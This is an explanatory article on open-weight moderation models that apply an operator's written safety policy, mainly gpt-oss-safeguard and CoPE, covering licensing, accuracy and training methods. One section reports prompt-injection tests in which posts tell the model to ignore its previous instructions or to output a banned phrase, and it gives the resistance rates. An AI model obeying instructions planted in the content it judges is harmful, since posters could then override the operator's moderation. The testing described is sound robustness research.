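# Who Sets the Safety Rules When Platforms Supply Their Own Policy to Open AI Models

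## How an operator comes to write the safety rules

Content moderation means finding posts, messages and images that break a platform's rules and deciding what to do about them. Large platforms carry too much material for people to review it all, so they use automated classifiers, which are models that label content as, for example, "safe" or "hate speech". AI companies also use classifiers to screen what people ask a chatbot and what the chatbot writes back.

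The company that trains a classifier has usually also decided what it counts as harmful. Some newer models instead take a written safety policy as input and judge content against it. Several of these are open-weight, which means that anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model on their own machines, where the maker can't see how it is used. The business that runs such a model also writes the safety policy it applies.

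That arrangement involves three parties. The model developer trains the model; OpenAI, Google and IBM all do this. The operator runs the model inside its own service, perhaps a forum or a game, and supplies the policy. The user writes the posts or chats that the model judges, or reads whatever gets through. (OpenAI's documents call the operator the "developer", meaning the developer of an application, so quotations from them need translating.)

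### Where a rule can sit

A model developer can train a safety rule, such as one against giving instructions for self-harm, into the model that writes the text. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that OpenAI's main reasoning models learn its safety policies directly during training. An operator who builds on such a model inherits the rule and has no text to edit. In *Granite. Trust Policy Tools*, Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues (2026) complain that the principles behind this kind of training are often vague and that the organisations using the models do not control them. They work at IBM, which offers tools for writing one's own policies, but they describe the situation fairly.

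The developer can instead put the rule in its usage terms. These formally bind the operator, but they have an effect only if someone notices a breach and acts on it. The rule can also be built into a fixed-taxonomy classifier, such as Meta's Llama Guard or Google's ShieldGemma, which is a model trained to recognise a list of harm categories that its developer chose. Finally, the operator can write the rule and give it to a policy-following model with each item to be judged.

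### How a classifier gets its boundary

Building a fixed-taxonomy classifier starts with a written policy. People apply that policy to thousands of examples and label each one safe or unsafe. Training then adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs match the labels. This step uses only the examples and their labels, not the policy document. As OpenAI describes it, the classifier infers the labellers' rule from what the unsafe examples have in common and how they differ from the safe ones.

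As a result, no one can change the boundary by editing a written rule. *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (2026), a paper on moderating images and text together, describes understanding of the content and the logic of the policy as "entangled in model weights." To allow something that the classifier now flags, the developer has to collect new examples, label them and train it again. An operator who only rents or downloads the classifier mostly has to accept the boundary as it is.

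A policy-following model has the text in front of it at the moment of judgment. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) gives the task a compact form. Call the task instruction I, the policy P and the content C. Software joins the three into one prompt, and a model with parameters θ returns a probability:

Pr(violation | I, P, C; θ)

The operator acts when that probability passes some threshold. For a fixed-taxonomy classifier, the expression is Pr(violation | C; θ), without P, because training has already built the policy into θ. Changing a rule in such a classifier therefore requires changing θ, whereas an operator who supplies the policy as P only has to edit a document.

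OpenAI and the open-source safety non-profit ROOST wrote the *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* for OpenAI's open-weight policy-following model. The guide recommends that a policy include an instruction, definitions of key terms, criteria for what violates the policy and what is safe, and a few borderline examples. The operator puts the policy in the system message, the part of a prompt that sets the model's task, and the post to be judged in the user message. The model can answer with just a 0 or 1, a category, or a verdict with a short reason and the numbers of the rules that apply.

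OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that its model needs more time and computing power. A large platform with a settled policy therefore has good reasons to keep a traditional classifier. A model like gpt-oss-safeguard makes most sense where the rules keep changing or labelled examples are scarce, as in many small communities.

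One model can also combine the two kinds. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a model with a taxonomy built around thirteen core categories that also accepts a custom policy in free text. But giving a policy to a classifier that wasn't trained to use one does little. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested models against 4,000 hand-labelled posts from the social network Bluesky. On a random sample of posts, Llama Guard had an F1 score of 0.14, while the general-purpose model Meta built it from scored 0.44. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged posts that were flagged correctly with the share of bad posts caught. Even with Bluesky's full policy, Llama Guard scored lower than the general-purpose model.

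A policy can also consist of decided cases instead of written rules. *Case as Judge* (2026) proposes a system that compares each new post with a library of such cases. An operator changes the standard by editing the library, so whoever edits it sets the policy, much as if they had written rules.

### One post, two verdicts

Suppose somebody writes this:

> I'm in week three of my cut. I'm eating 1,200 calories and doing an hour of cardio a day, and I'm down from 84 kg to 79. How do I keep my lifts up for the last fortnight?

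A "cut" is a planned period of eating less to lose fat. The post is invented, but real forums publish rules that would treat it in opposite ways. SANE Forums is an Australian peer-support site for mental health. Its moderators remove or edit posts that recommend diets, describe weight-loss strategies or give any numbers for weight, calories or exercise, according to *A guide for discussing eating disorders and body image* by the contributor Peregrinefalcon. The National Eating Disorders Association's *Public Guest Blogger Guidelines* (2025) explain the worry behind such rules, which is that people with eating disorders can treat another sufferer's thinness as a target to beat, and that figures for intake or weight can make a well-meant post harmful.

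In *Introduction and Forum Rules*, the dietitian Robert Santana asks posters on a nutrition board for barbell trainees to state their current weight, an estimate of their body fat and, if they know them, their calorie totals. The other forum deletes these details. Santana also lists training during a cut among the good topics.

Here are two short policies that follow that approach, one for a recovery forum and one for a bodybuilding forum. The ban on purging and fasting was added to the bodybuilding policy so that it would forbid something.

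| | Eating-disorder recovery forum | Bodybuilding forum |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Return 1 if the post breaks this policy and 0 if it does not. Cite the rule. | Return 1 if the post breaks this policy and 0 if it does not. Cite the rule. |
| Violates | R1: any number for weight, calories or exercise. R2: describing or recommending a weight-loss method. | B1: encouraging vomiting, laxative misuse or going without food altogether. |
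| Safe | R3: feelings, setbacks and recovery, in general terms. | B2: questions about one's own cut, with weight, calories and training. |
| Content | The post above | The post above |
| Verdict | 1 (R1, R2) | 0 (B2) |

These are the verdicts a careful reader would reach from the texts, worked out by hand. A model might still get one wrong. Which of the two is accurate depends on the policy being applied. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, faced this problem when evaluating their own policy-following model. The usual test sets assume one right label for each post, so they had to score every label against a particular policy.

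A fixed-taxonomy classifier gets only the post, so it returns the same answer to both forums, and that answer is wrong for one of them. The operator could raise or lower the threshold, but that would make the classifier looser or stricter on everything in the category, including both meal plans and purging tips.

For someone of 79 kg who trains every day, 1,200 calories is a severe diet, and the person asking may be ill. The correct output is still 0, because the bodybuilding policy has no rule about eating too little. The forum decides whether to add one, such as a B3 against very low intakes without medical supervision. A new rule would apply from the next post onward, with no retraining.

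### Judging and writing are separate abilities

A judging model labels content that already exists. CoPE, the 9-billion-parameter model that Chakrabarti and colleagues released, outputs a single 0 or 1. Whether a chatbot will write someone a starvation diet depends on the chatbot's own training and instructions, and giving a separate judging model a lenient policy, such as the bodybuilding one, doesn't change either.

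gpt-oss-safeguard is a less tidy case, because OpenAI made it from a general model that can chat. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) advises against using it that way, then reports tests of that very use, on the grounds that with an open model somebody may try. Asked for forbidden content in a chat, the models did about as well as the ones OpenAI had built them from, with lower scores in some categories. So a model can learn to apply whatever policy an operator supplies and still mostly refuse to write harmful material itself.

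The separation has limits. Operators often use a judge to screen a chatbot's replies, and if the judge's policy is lenient, whatever the chatbot does write reaches the user. An operator can also train the chatbot further to follow its policy, and Baracaldo and colleagues built tools for this. Their two sample policies cover alcohol. The one for places where adults may drink rules out requests about minors obtaining beer, and the one for places that prohibit alcohol rules out even recipes containing it. Their software turns such a policy file into training examples for a chatbot. The same file can also serve as the standard that IBM's judging model, Granite Guardian 4.1, uses to check replies. Training the chatbot takes data, computing power and a deliberate decision, which permission to write a judge's policy does not provide.

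### Four powers inside "setting the rules"

Setting the rules includes writing a rule, interpreting it, seeing how it is applied and stopping a bad one. Different parties can hold these powers, so it is too simple to say that the operator now sets the rules.

Writing the rules is the task that passes most clearly to the operator, though others still contribute. Majumdar and colleagues counted 3,014 words in Bluesky's moderation policy and 26,298 in Meta's. According to the OpenAI guide, gpt-oss-safeguard can handle policies of about 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but early testing suggests that 400 to 600 works best. Someone has to shorten the long document, and whoever chooses which exceptions to keep is writing rules. An operator who copies a ready-made template leaves most of the writing to the template's author.

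The model still partly determines how an operator's policy is interpreted. Majumdar and colleagues gave the same complete Bluesky policy to two open-weight models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5. The models usually agreed. When they disagreed, Gemma 4 often labelled a post rude and Qwen 3.5 labelled it safe. When the researchers asked for the relevant passages, Gemma 4 more often cited the definition of rudeness, while Qwen 3.5 more often cited the exceptions. An operator choosing between these models is therefore also choosing between two interpretations of its policy, probably without knowing it.

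Tighter drafting helps a model apply the policy as written. Chakrabarti and colleagues trained CoPE only on policies clear enough for independent readers to reach nearly the same labels. They warn that a loose rule, such as one against "offensive content about protected groups", lets a model fall back on general associations about what sounds offensive. They also admit that policies on highly subjective categories may never be that clear. In those categories, the model developer still influences the outcome through training.

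The operator is mainly the one who can see how a rule works in practice, because it has the posts and the verdicts. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the operator can also read the model's reasoning, although OpenAI cautions that this may contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the supplied policy. CoPE gives no reasons. The developer of an open-weight model sees none of this unless the operator shares it, and a user may learn only that a post has disappeared.

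The power to stop a bad policy is the hardest to assign to anyone. A developer can cut off a customer who uses a model on the developer's own servers, but once people have downloaded the model, the developer has only the licence to rely on. Chakrabarti and colleagues suggest licences that prohibit mass surveillance and let the licensor restrict use of the model after a violation. They acknowledge that these licences are difficult to enforce and expect them to help most where the rule of law holds. That is a serious concession, because they worry most about censorship by authoritarian governments.

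### The dispute

Those who favour letting operators write the rules argue from pluralism and fit to context. A recovery forum and a bodybuilding forum each have good reasons for their own standards, and Chakrabarti and colleagues expect the biggest gains for small communities that could not afford their own classifier and so adopted larger platforms' defaults. The argument against is that a fixed taxonomy, however crude, held every operator that used it to the same minimum set of prohibitions, whereas an operator's own policy has no such minimum unless somebody builds one in. Responsibility also becomes easier to dodge, since the developer can blame the operator's text and the operator can blame how the model applied it. Chakrabarti and colleagues acknowledge some of these concerns. They cite a Freedom House finding that legal frameworks in at least 21 countries require or encourage platforms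 to use machine learning to remove disfavoured speech, and they leave open whether models like theirs will bring more diverse speech or new kinds of abuse. They are more hopeful about accountability because people can read and argue with a written policy, unlike a boundary buried in a model's parameters, though this benefit depends on somebody outside the operator being able to read the policy.

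## The release of gpt-oss-safeguard: what OpenAI handed over and what it kept

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard on 29 October 2025 as a research preview, in two sizes. The larger model has 117 billion parameters and fits on a single 80 GB data-centre graphics processor. The smaller has 21 billion and, according to OpenAI's help page, suits operators who need faster answers or have weaker hardware. Both read only text. OpenAI made them by further training gpt-oss, a pair of general open-weight models from August 2025. It tested them before release with ROOST, the chat platform Discord and the firms SafetyKit and Tomoro.

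An operator who downloads the models is subject to the Apache 2.0 licence and a usage policy. Apache 2.0 is a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the models, including in commercial products. The usage policy was written for the gpt-oss family and also covers the safeguard models, according to OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025). OpenAI's *USAGE POLICY* for gpt-oss-20b is two sentences long and lists no specific prohibitions. In the first sentence, OpenAI says it hopes people will use its tools "safely, responsibly, and democratically", with as much control as possible over how they do so. The second reads, "By using OpenAI gpt-oss-20b, you agree to comply with all applicable law." The larger model has the same terms. Its policy had been placed in the smaller model's files by mistake, and dkundel-openai and Enes corrected this in *Update the model name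 in USAGE_POLICY* by changing only the model's name.

Only the second sentence is binding, and operators already had to obey the law. In some places the two sentences conflict. Where the law requires platforms to remove criticism of the government, an operator can comply only by censoring people, which is not democratic use.

OpenAI sets much stricter terms for customers who use models on its own servers. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version that applies from 20 November 2026, contain dozens of prohibitions, including bans on promoting disordered eating and on academic dishonesty. They also forbid classifying individuals by their social behaviour or personal traits. An operator who wrote a policy for sorting forum members by apparent religion would break that rule on OpenAI's servers. If the same operator ran gpt-oss-safeguard on its own machines, only the law would restrict this,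 because the *Usage policies* cover OpenAI's services and the operator wouldn't be using one.

### A tool OpenAI built for itself

gpt-oss-safeguard descends from an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. To train it, OpenAI gave a model labelling tasks under written policies and rewarded it when its judgments matched the correct judgments of human experts. Over many such tasks the model learned to reason from the text of a policy to a verdict.

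Safety Reasoner lets OpenAI change its own rules quickly. When OpenAI launches a new model, it often starts with a strict policy and uses a lot of computing power to apply it carefully, then adjusts the policy as it learns which risks occur in practice. For image generation and the video model Sora 2, Safety Reasoner checked outputs step by step so that OpenAI could block unsafe ones while they were still being generated. OpenAI could already edit a rule without retraining a classifier, and the October release let everyone else do the same.

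OpenAI did not release Safety Reasoner itself. It calls gpt-oss-safeguard an open-weight implementation of the same approach, and its test results list Safety Reasoner separately, with a higher score on the hardest test. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* therefore overstates the release when it describes gpt-oss-safeguard as a core component of OpenAI's safety system and as a model already used in important products.

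OpenAI handed over:

- the weights of both models, which operators can run, study and train further;
- the model's reasoning, which whoever runs it can read in full;
- the choice of policy.

It kept:

- the full policies that it applies to its own products;
- the labelled data behind the training, apart from a sample policy and a "golden set" of examples that OpenAI supplies with its prompting guide;
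- Safety Reasoner, the stronger model.

OpenAI intends the model's reasoning for developers and safety staff. The model's page on Hugging Face, the site that hosts the download, includes a warning against showing the reasoning to general users.

Because OpenAI kept its policies and labels private, outsiders also cannot compare the rules it recommends with the ones it applies to itself, or see which expert judgments it rewarded its model for matching. It has since published some ready-made policies for operators, beginning with those on teen safety in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

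### What the accuracy figures measure

OpenAI evaluated the models on one internal test and two public datasets. In the internal test, the model received several policies at once. The public datasets were a moderation set that OpenAI released in 2022 and ToxicChat, a collection of messages that people sent to an open-source chatbot. The table gives F1 as a percentage.

| Model | Multi-policy accuracy | 2022 moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
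|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The figures in the first column are low partly because OpenAI counted an item as correct only if the model gave the right label under every policy in the prompt. A model that is right 90% of the time on each of five policies, with independent errors, would score 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

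So the model could score 46.3% and still label most posts correctly under each policy. If the test used five policies, and errors were again independent, the score would imply about 86% accuracy on each one; with ten policies, it would imply about 93%. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies the test used, so outsiders can compare the models with each other but can't tell how often any of them would be wrong under a single policy.

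The extra training raised the larger model's score almost 14 points above that of the gpt-oss model it came from. OpenAI found it surprising that both safeguard models beat gpt-5-thinking, a much bigger general model. But the smaller one did so by only 0.4 points, and OpenAI reports no margin of error for this test.

Safety Reasoner is about 6 points ahead of the larger released model when tested on many policies at once, but at most 2 points ahead of either released model on ToxicChat and level with both on the 2022 set. For ToxicChat, OpenAI used one short handwritten prompt, which is closer to what a small forum would supply. OpenAI and ROOST also warn in their guide that each additional policy in a prompt reduces accuracy somewhat. A forum with one page of rules therefore probably loses little by not having the internal model, while a large platform that checks posts against a dozen policies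 together may lose more. However, OpenAI ran all of these tests itself, and independent ones come later.

### Cost, and the filter in front

OpenAI suggests training a classifier for the more complex risks, because trained classifiers can still do better than reasoning from a policy. It also says that reasoning from a policy works especially well in highly nuanced areas. The choice depends mostly on whether the operator has thousands of labelled examples, so the two recommendations conflict less than they seem to.

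In some of OpenAI's recent launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing power. That was a peak, reached while OpenAI was applying deliberately strict policies to its own products, so it isn't an estimate of what a forum would need. It does explain why OpenAI doesn't run the full method on everything. For biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers first select potentially relevant material, and Safety Reasoner evaluates only that material. Sometimes it also runs in the background so users don't have to wait, and OpenAI intervenes afterwards if it detects a problem.

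OpenAI recommends the same kind of first filter to operators. If the recovery forum uses a general self-harm classifier to choose which posts gpt-oss-safeguard checks, a cheerful post about eating 1,200 calories a day may never reach the model. The forum has its own rule against such figures, but the classifier's developer has decided which posts are checked against that rule. An operator can avoid this by building its own filter or by checking every post, but both cost money.

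Newer products have made the second option cheaper. In October 2026 the moderation company Musubi released PolicyLM-1.7B, a small open-weight model that takes a policy in plain English and returns only a yes or no. Sada El-Balad's *ثورة في مراقبة المحتوى*, an Egyptian news report, reports the company's claim that the model applies a policy in under 50 milliseconds.

That month, OpenAI itself began general sales of the Decisions API, a hosted service that answers customer-defined questions with a probability, a choice from a list or a score. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、判断処理に特化した「Decisions API」を一般提供* (2026) gives the price as $0.10 per million input tokens, with no charge for output. An operator who included a 600-token policy in the question and sent a million posts of 100 tokens each would pay about $70. Slowness and cost therefore seem to come more from long written reasoning than from following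 a policy. An operator who uses the API for speed gives up the readable reasoning, one of the main things OpenAI handed over with gpt-oss-safeguard.

### Who holds the top position

A prompt to a gpt-oss model consists of messages with different roles. When they conflict, the model should obey the system message first, then the developer message (the "developer" is again the operator), then the user message, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard on examples of such conflicts so that it would follow this order. OpenAI wanted companies that host the model for others to be able to set limits in the system message, while their customers set their own limits in the developer message.

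In principle, a hosting company could use this hierarchy to set a minimum standard for all its customers. Its system message might tell the model to flag every threat of violence, even those that a lower-ranked policy permits. But an operator that runs the weights itself writes both the system message and the developer message. The operator's instructions then rank above its users' posts, and no other party's instructions rank higher.

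OpenAI's advice on where to put the policy varies. The guide it wrote with ROOST puts it in the system message, while its help page recommends the developer message. The choice makes little difference when an operator runs the model on its own machine. It would matter a good deal to a host that wanted to enforce minimum safety rules, because the customer's policy would have to go in the lower-priority message. Groq, which runs the smaller model for customers, puts the customer's policy in the system message in its sample code.

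The model's obedience to the hierarchy is also imperfect. OpenAI tested conflicts between the user message and the messages above it, which matters for moderation because the user message contains the post. A poster can write instructions into it, and Groq's sample includes a post that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions. In one of OpenAI's tests, a higher message told the model never to output a certain phrase, such as "access granted", and a user message tried to trick it into doing so. These are the shares of attempts that the models resisted:

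| Where the ban stood | gpt-oss-120b | safeguard-120b | gpt-oss-20b | safeguard-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System message | 91.2% | 80.7% | 79.3% | 64.2% |
| Developer message | 90.9% | 78.9% | 66.1% | 43.9% |

(OpenAI's table labels the last column with the larger model's name, apparently by mistake.) The safeguard models did worse in every comparison here, and the smaller one broke the ban more than half the time when it was in the developer message. The larger safeguard model did better, however, at keeping its system prompt secret, succeeding in 99.3% of attempts, against 83.2% for the model it came from. OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguard models tend to do worse on these conflicts and says that more research is needed to explain why.

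These were chat tests, so they don't measure how often a post written to trick the model could change a moderation verdict. OpenAI published no result for conflicts between the system message and the developer message, and a hosting company's minimum rules would depend on how the model handles those conflicts.

### The levers that stay with the servers

OpenAI has several ways to control operators who use its hosted services, including monitoring their use. By default, it keeps logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse. These logs may contain prompts and responses, though approved customers can have their content left out. A policy that an operator sends with each post is part of the prompt, so it could appear in the logs.

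OpenAI can also close accounts. Its *Our commitment to community safety* describes automated systems that flag suspicious activity and lists loss of access among the penalties. By October 2025 the company had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks that broke its usage policies, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). The report's examples are scams and authoritarian control of populations. They show that OpenAI acts against some customers, but not that it would act against a platform with lenient rules.

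Finally, OpenAI can change or withdraw the service while customers are using it. It revised its usage policies on 21 October 2026, and the new version took effect on 20 November. It shut down its video service for developers on 24 September 2026.

OpenAI loses these controls once an operator downloads the weights. In its model card for gpt-oss, OpenAI says that it can neither add safeguards nor revoke access after release, and the same is true of the safeguard models. On its help page, it says that it receives no data from models that operators host themselves unless they share it. It offers a form for reporting content that violates its policies, but somebody outside OpenAI has to notice the content first. If an operator rents the model from a hosting company, that company may have logs and can close the account, though the operator can move to another host or to its own hardware.

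ROOST presents the same permanence as an advantage, promising a shared resource that "can never be withdrawn or rolled back". Small platforms do benefit, because they can build on the model without worrying that OpenAI will discontinue it or tighten the terms. But nobody can recall a flawed version either. If OpenAI fixed the model's vulnerability to instructions hidden in posts, each operator would still have to find out about the new version and install it.

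An operator can write its own rules without open weights, and the developer can still keep the means to intervene. A customer of the Decisions API, for example, defines the question, while OpenAI keeps its 30-day logs, its usage policies and its power to end the service. When OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, it gave up both the choice of policy and the means to intervene.

### Whether any policy is off limits

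None of OpenAI's documents for gpt-oss-safeguard prevents an operator from applying a permissive policy. The usage policy requires only lawful conduct. The guide calls the operator's text the model's "governing logic" and doesn't name any kind of policy the model should refuse to apply. The technical report doesn't describe any check on a policy before the model uses it. OpenAI's announcement says that operators can apply any policy and that they decide "how, if at all," to use the verdicts.

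That last freedom would let the operator override even a model with a built-in minimum. If gpt-oss-safeguard flagged threats of violence under a policy that allowed them, the operator's software could ignore the flag. The model might depart from such a policy to some degree because of its safety prior, which is what it learned in training about what is harmful. That would influence the verdict, but the operator would still decide what happens to the post.

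The change is easy to exaggerate, because a platform that wanted to allow nearly everything could always switch off its classifier, even one with a fixed taxonomy. A policy-following model gives operators more precision without requiring them to collect labelled examples. They can now permit one kind of abuse while forbidding the rest. They can also remove one kind of political speech and leave everything else alone, which takes a good classifier.

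### One company's view of safety

When the models came out, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the technology site VentureBeat that safety standards reflect the values of the organisation that writes them and the weaknesses of its models. If the whole industry adopted OpenAI's standards, he argued, one view of safety could become entrenched before anyone had properly explored what other parts of society need.

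In its announcement, ROOST says that operators bring their own policies, so they "don't have to adopt OpenAI's rules and standards". This is correct as far as the written rules go, because OpenAI's terms don't require an operator to copy any of its policies.

But Thickstun's point also applies to the training and tools that surround the written rules. OpenAI trained the original gpt-oss models to follow its own safety policies by default, and gpt-oss-safeguard started from those models. OpenAI's account implies but doesn't quite state that it then trained gpt-oss-safeguard the way it had trained Safety Reasoner. If so, experts chosen by OpenAI also decided what counted as applying a policy correctly. An operator can replace the policy in the prompt but can't easily remove what the model has already learned. Operators without anyone to write policies are also likely to start from OpenAI's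 templates, and those who put OpenAI's hosted moderation classifier in front of the model reintroduce its categories.

The idea that the whole industry will adopt OpenAI's standards has less support. Hugging Face's page for the larger model has shown 5,595 downloads in a month. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one downloaded copy can classify millions of posts and a hosting company's customers don't need to download the model at all, but the figure doesn't suggest dominance. Operators can also choose policy-following models from IBM, Musubi and others, whose developers will have made different judgments in training.

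OpenAI's influence is likely to be greatest where an operator's policy is vague or doesn't cover a case. The bodybuilding forum has no rule against eating very little, so the correct verdict on the 1,200-calorie post is 0. A model first trained on OpenAI's rules, which forbid promoting disordered eating, might return 1 anyway.

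## Do the models obey the operator's policy? Training methods and tests

If the bodybuilding forum's model did return 1 on the 1,200-calorie post, it might have misread the policy, or it might have followed its safety prior. If it followed its prior, the deciding rule came from the developer's training. Writing the policy gives an operator control only to the extent that the model applies it.

Ordinary accuracy tests are bad at detecting whether a model follows the operator's policy. If a policy bans violent threats and the model already treats threats as harmful, it will score well whether or not it uses the policy. The informative cases are those where the policy conflicts with the model's existing judgment, so a good training method or test has to create them.

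### Training on contradictions

Chakrabarti and colleagues trained CoPE, which the company Zentropi released in 2025, with a method they call Contradictory Example Training. Each example consists of a policy, a post and the post's correct label under that policy. The same post appears many times, under policies that require different labels.

This example uses two opposed policies on hate speech, modeled on a pair in the CoPE paper. The broad policy prohibits even small slights against any of a long list of protected groups. The narrow policy prohibits only threats of violence against a few named groups. The posts are invented, and both policies are assumed to protect the group in question.

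| Post | Broad policy | Narrow policy |
|---|---|---|
| "You're very articulate for someone from your country." | 1 | 0 |
| "If one more of them moves into our street, I'm getting my bat." | 1 | 1 |
| "The bus was late again." | 0 | 0 |

A model that ignores the policy has to give the first post the same label under both policies, so it will be wrong once. Showing it more posts of this kind doesn't help, because their labels also contradict each other. To get both labels right, the model has to use the text of the policy. Neither policy has to be sensible, as long as each one has a clear answer for the post.

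The team built up the contradictions in stages:

1. They wrote a moderate "seed" policy for each of seven subjects: hate speech, sexual content, violent threats, harassment, self-harm, drug sales and toxicity, meaning incivility towards other people in a conversation.
2. They made four variants of each seed, from very permissive to very strict. To loosen a policy they narrowed its prohibitions and added exceptions, and to tighten it they did the reverse.
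3. For some subjects, they made three to five small changes to each of the five policies, such as dropping one protected group and keeping the others. This gave roughly 15 to 25 policies per subject.
4. They labelled the same posts again under every policy and trained Google's Gemma 2 9B on the combined set.

The small changes in the third stage probably matter a lot. A model could do well on the first five policies by estimating how strict each one sounds and flagging more or fewer posts accordingly. This fails when two policies differ only in whether they protect one particular group.

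### Checking a policy against its own paraphrase

The method needs a correct label for every post under every policy, which would take people a very long time to produce by hand. Chakrabarti and colleagues therefore developed Binocular Labeling, which uses two wordings of one policy to find the difficult cases:

1. Someone drafts a policy. A language model, Claude 3 Opus, rewrites it with different words and the same meaning, and a person tidies up the result.
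2. SafetyKit, a moderation tool built on GPT-4, labels the same posts under each wording.
3. People look only at the posts that received two different labels and decide which label is more faithful to the policy.
4. They rewrite the draft to remove the ambiguity they found, then repeat the process until the two sets of labels agree with an F1 above 0.9.

If each wording flags 100 posts, an F1 of 0.9 means that the two sets have 90 posts in common. The team then corrected the remaining disagreements by hand.

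This finds ambiguous wording efficiently, but it is likely to miss errors that GPT-4 makes under both wordings. Suppose GPT-4 flags a certain kind of joke as hateful even under a policy that allows it. Both wordings produce the same wrong label, so no one reviews it and it goes into the training data. A consistent safety prior in the labelling model would cause this sort of error.

### CoPE's accuracy by subject

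The researchers tested CoPE on posts and policy variants they had kept out of training. Precision is the share of flagged posts that broke the policy, and recall is the share of violations the model caught.

| Subject | CoPE precision | CoPE recall | CoPE F1 | GPT-4o F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 89% | 93% | 91% | 87% |
| Hate speech (public Ethos dataset) | 80% | 88% | 84% | 84% |
| Toxicity | 93% | 87% | 90% | 75% |
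| Sexual content | 96% | 83% | 89% | 82% |
| Self-harm | 83% | 93% | 88% | 88% |
| Harassment | 69% | 78% | 73% | 30% |

The CoPE researchers say they evaluated all seven subjects, but their results tables leave out violent threats and drug sales. Of the other five, CoPE did worst on harassment. Almost a third of the posts it flagged as harassment were allowed under the policy it had been given, and the researchers don't know whether the data or the subject itself caused the errors.

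These are good results for a model small enough to run on a single graphics card, but they only partly show whether it obeys the operator's policy. The tables pool permissive and strict policies, so they can't show whether CoPE makes more mistakes when a policy allows something that most people find offensive. Except for Ethos, the test policies also come from the same seeds as the training policies. On Ethos, two fixed-taxonomy classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, scored 83% and 82%, nearly as well as CoPE, so being able to read a policy helps very little when the policy defines hate speech in roughly the usual way.

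CoPE's training also left out rules that depend on whether a claim is true or what its author intended. Many real policies contain such rules, for example a ban on posts meant to deceive buyers.

Other developers reward a model for correct verdicts instead of showing it contradictory labels. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a family of such models for checking the behaviour of AI agents. Each rule has an identifier that means something only within the policy supplied, so the model can't learn that "rule 3" is always about violence. The 4-billion-parameter version was 89.3% accurate on one benchmark and 71.8% on another, DynaBench. This large gap suggests that a developer's headline figure may not hold for an operator's own policy.

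### Exceptions and invented concepts

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models handle longer and more complicated policies. The team, from ByteDance and the University of Melbourne, used AI models to write 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots, then wrote three policies for each. The 3,000 policies contain 61,699 distinct rules. For each conversation, the model being tested had to list every rule the chatbot broke.

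At the lowest level, a policy has about 16 rules, each independent of the others. The middle level adds exceptions and conditions, bringing the average to about 29 rules. The top level has 33 rules on average and restates the policy in terms of a fictional framework, with concepts that can't have appeared in the model's training data.

The researchers tested gpt-oss-safeguard in two ways. In the first, it read the whole policy and listed which rules were broken. In the second, it was given the relevant parts of the policy and judged one rule at a time, and software combined the answers. The table shows how often the final list was exactly right, with OpenAI's general model GPT-5.5 for comparison.

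| Model and method | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Fictional framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |

An exact match is a strict standard, since a conversation breaks about six rules on average and one mistake makes the whole list wrong. Many operators only need to know whether a post breaks any rule at all. But strict scoring is not the only reason for the 2.0% result, because Zhang and colleagues also counted disagreements on individual rules and found many. At the middle level, when the model read whole policies, 52% of the rules in either its list or the answer key were in only one of them. When it judged one rule at a time, this fell to 14%.

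gpt-oss-safeguard can usually tell whether a particular rule applies, even when the rule has exceptions, but it does poorly when it has to combine about 29 rules. GPT-5.5 does much better. An operator could avoid the problem by asking about each rule separately, but someone would first have to work out which exceptions belong to which rules, and the operator would pay for about 29 judgments instead of one.

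Exceptions are hard for models to apply. Suppose the bodybuilding forum changes its ban on going without food to exempt fasts ordered by a doctor. Somebody writes, "My doctor made me fast before surgery last year, so I know three days without food before a weigh-in is fine. Try it." The post mentions a doctor and a fast, but the exception doesn't cover it. The model has to find the ban, notice the exception and check whether it applies before deciding. Zhang and colleagues found that models often apply an exception because one phrase resembles it and miss the context that rules it out. Exceptions were the largest source of error for most models at the middle level.

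Conditions can also forbid what a policy generally allows. The forum might allow calorie figures but forbid them when the poster is under 18. A post that looks fine on its own can then be a violation because the poster gave their age elsewhere in the conversation.

The fictional framework also requires the model to learn new vocabulary before it can apply any rule. A policy might call calorie figures "ballast" and permit ballast only to members with "green standing". General knowledge about diets wouldn't tell the model what either term means. In one case that Zhang and colleagues examined, GPT-5.5 handled a condition correctly in plain language. When the same condition used invented terms, the model listed it as a broken rule instead of using it to decide whether another rule had been broken. The top-level policies are also longer, which probably accounts for some of the fall in scores.

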